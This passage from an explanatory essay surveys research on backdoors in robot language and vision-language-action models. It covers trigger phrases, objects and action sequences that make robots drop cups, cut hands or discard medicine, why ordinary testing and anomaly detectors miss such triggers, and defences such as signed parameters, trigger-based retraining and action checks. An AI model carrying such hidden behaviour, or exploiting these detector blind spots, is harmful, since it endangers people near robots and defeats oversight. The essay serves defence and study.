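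The two studies disagree about whether words can work as triggers. An and colleagues rejected them because π0 hardly reacted to changes in its instructions. When they deleted the word "bowl" from a request to put the bowl on the plate, the arm did it anyway. But they tested an untampered model, which had not been trained to react to a particular phrase. TrapVLA shows that training can make a VLA respond to a phrase very reliably, so a VLA's usual insensitivity to wording does not protect it against trigger phrases.

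A humanoid's moving head would probably not be much protection. In simulation, the upside-down cup still triggered the hidden behaviour more than 95 per cent of the time at half or twice its original size, and in other positions. When the cup stood upright or lay on its side, the failure rate stayed near 10 per cent.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a planner has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and exactly one of them triggers a hidden behaviour. A tester who tries 1,000 different words at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If the trigger is a particular pair of words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and 1,000 attempts have a one in 2.5 million chance.

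Testing words will not find a trigger that is not a word, and nobody can list every object, garment and arrangement of items that a camera might see. *Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) used a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions as the trigger, in simulations with several robots and language models. Such a robot could behave well for weeks, then stop or crash after happening to perform that sequence. Yang planted the backdoor by manipulating the controller's instructions, so checking only a fingerprint of the model's weights might not reveal it.

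Real backdoors can be easier to find than the example suggests, because words other than their triggers sometimes set them off. In the planner with 20 triggers, other words set off the harmful plan 1.6 per cent of the time. If these misfires were spread evenly over all words, a tester who added 100 random words to requests, one at a time, would see at least one harmful plan about 80 per cent of the time. The chance is lower if the misfires cluster on a few words or tasks, but the test takes little effort and is worth doing. A backdoor with many triggers is also easier to find. If 20 of 50,000 words are triggers, a tester who tries 1,000 words at random will find at least one trigger about a third of the time.

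A test with no unusual words can still expose a badly made backdoor. The planner that scored 99.4 per cent on clean requests produced a harmful step in about six plans out of 1,000, so 300 ordinary test runs would have about an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one. But two of the other planners scored 100 per cent, and an attacker would probably choose to release one of those.

This limits what a certificate based on test runs can mean. Let p be the robot's failure rate without the trigger, s its failure rate with the trigger, and q the share of requests in which the trigger appears. The overall failure rate is

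(1 − q) × p + q × s.

An ordinary test contains no triggers, so q is zero and the test measures only p. Three million runs would reveal no more about s than 300. In use, the attacker may be able to choose q. If p is 0.1 per cent and s is 98 per cent, a trigger in every tenth request raises the failure rate to 9.9 per cent. An attacker may want only one failure at the right moment, for example when the robot is holding a kettle.

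TrapVLA's everyday phrases are a special case because they could turn up in a test by accident. If users say such a phrase once in 500 requests, 300 realistic test runs have a 45 per cent chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see the robot drop one cup and probably record an ordinary failure.

A certificate based on test runs should therefore not state that the model has no hidden behaviour. It should also specify the exact add-on parameters, because MuTRAP leaves the central model unchanged.

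### Would an attacker bother?

An attacker who can train a hidden behaviour into a robot's model probably has simpler ways to harm one person in one room. A technician who tunes a hospital's planner could usually loosen a bolt instead, and an intruder who gets in through a software flaw may be able to command the robot directly. MuTRAP's attacker has to get a strange word into an instruction at the right time, and the word would stand out in a log.

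But the objection assumes the attacker has access to the victim's robot. In FlowHijack, the attacker downloads an open model, tampers with it and publishes it as an improved version. Other developers then build it into their robots, and the attacker may never learn where those robots are. The attacker doesn't have to be present to set off the backdoor either, if the trigger is a plaid shirt or a common phrase.

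An attacker can also easily deny causing these failures, because a gripper that opens a little early looks like the clumsiness people expect from robots, whereas a loosened bolt is evidence of sabotage. A competitor or hostile government that wanted a maker's robots to seem unreliable might find such failures more useful than making a robot stab someone. This motive is plausible, though these studies report no case outside research.

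### Control over data and add-on parameters

MuTRAP's attack requires the attacker to supply the tuning data or run the tuning. A robot's maker can restrict who does either, accept only add-on parameters signed by a known supplier, and keep records that trace each model to its training data. None of this requires guessing the trigger. The studies do not measure how well these controls work, and a known supplier may have started from a tampered model.

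Retraining a model of doubtful origin on trustworthy examples may not remove a hidden behaviour. An and colleagues tried this on a cruder version of their attack, one that locks the arm in a fixed pose. After 10,000 training steps, the attack's success rate fell only from 100 to 68 per cent on one group of tasks and from 73 to 56 per cent on another. Normal performance stayed high, so a maker would have had no sign that the retraining had failed.

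### Searching for the trigger

Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, but most rely on the assumption that one trigger dominates. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that many triggers would weaken such searches. This seems likely, but they left tests of defences to future work.

Filtering the instructions does not work against ordinary phrases. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that deletes words which make a sentence less natural. At its default setting, it removed part of the trigger in only 4 of 148 instructions and damaged 29 of 37 harmless ones. They also asked OpenAI's Codex whether each instruction had been maliciously modified, and Codex missed all 148. This is not surprising, since the phrases are harmful only when given to the tampered model.

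Visual triggers are easier to find if they are small and separate from the task. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for abnormal patterns in the VLA's internal uncertainty about the camera image. It then covers small parts of the image until the pattern returns to normal, and fills in the part responsible. Against the BadVLA attack, this cut the attacker's average success from 100 to 7 per cent, and normal success fell by at most about one percentage point. Fu and colleagues do not promise recovery when the trigger changes the whole image or cannot be separated from an object in the task. In those cases the system is supposed to stop safely, which is itself difficult for a humanoid.

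The detector in *TMT* (2026) learns what a VLA's internal activity looks like in normal runs and raises an alarm when it deviates. The researchers trained it on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on others, against three attacks:

| Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The task breaks down (BadVLA) | 100% | 0.6% |
| The robot pursues the attacker's goal instead | 83% | 8.6% |
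| The gripper opens | 74% | 0% |

When the trigger redirects a robot to another goal, the robot can still move smoothly and competently towards it, which may be why detectors of abnormal behaviour struggle with this attack. TrustVLA detected every BadVLA run but only 18 per cent of the redirected runs, and it raised false alarms in 51 per cent of normal ones. Of five general detectors of failures and anomalies, four caught at most 15 per cent of the redirected runs, and the fifth raised alarms equally often with and without the trigger. Several did much better when the researchers trained them on all the tasks, so unfamiliar tasks were a large part of the problem. A maker's existing failure detector should not count as protection against backdoors.

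The detector in *TMT* has a weakness that its scores don't show. One half monitors a single step between two layers of the network, and that step is selected only after the other half has caught a first triggered run on a familiar task. For the gripper attack on new tasks, the other half detected only 15 per cent of triggered runs, so the first attack might succeed. On a real WidowX arm, the full detector made no mistakes on two new tasks, but neither did a much simpler method, so that test was probably easy.

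The same researchers removed backdoors by retraining the tampered VLAs on matching scenes with and without the trigger. The models' task success rate with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 per cent. The method worked far better than retraining on clean examples alone, but it requires knowing the trigger, so it can repair a model only after somebody has discovered the attack.

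### Checking the action and ignoring the instruction

A check that never receives the instruction cannot react to a trigger word in it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with MuTRAP's, gives a planner's output to a second, trusted language model. In the full method, this second model checks one step at a time, together with the relevant objects and the earlier steps, and can halt the robot.

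Six models judged household plans, some with harmful steps inserted. When the models read each plan as a whole, at least 90 per cent of the plans they flagged were harmful. The best model caught 96 per cent of the harmful plans and the worst caught 51 per cent. Judging step by step helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones flag too many harmless steps, and some flagged the robot for walking towards a bin. With one model, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93 to 69 per cent. That share would be far lower in a home, where hardly any plans are malicious.

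These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. The harmful plans they judged did not come from MuTRAP, but "cut hand" should be easier to spot than many of them. The judges did worst on plans that led to lost belongings. In a demonstration on a real robot, the plan for serving coffee included throwing away a box with medicine in it, which looks like tidying up unless the judge keeps track of what is in the box.

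A VLA produces no written plan, so a check has to examine its movements. An and colleagues rejected movements that ended more than 10 centimetres from the target. This cut the success of the fixed-pose attack from 100 to 18 per cent, but the subtle attack still succeeded 82 per cent of the time, because a hand can miss a cup by much less than 10 centimetres. The check also needs at least part of the instruction to identify the object the person wanted.

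Some physical rules can block a harmful action whatever command the planner sends. A controller could stop any blade that comes within 30 centimetres of a hand, which would have prevented the laboratory stabbing if the robot had recognised the toy hand. A limit on distance or force would not stop a gripper from releasing a cup of hot coffee too early, but the controller could prevent this by keeping the gripper closed until a wrist sensor shows that the table is supporting the cup's weight.
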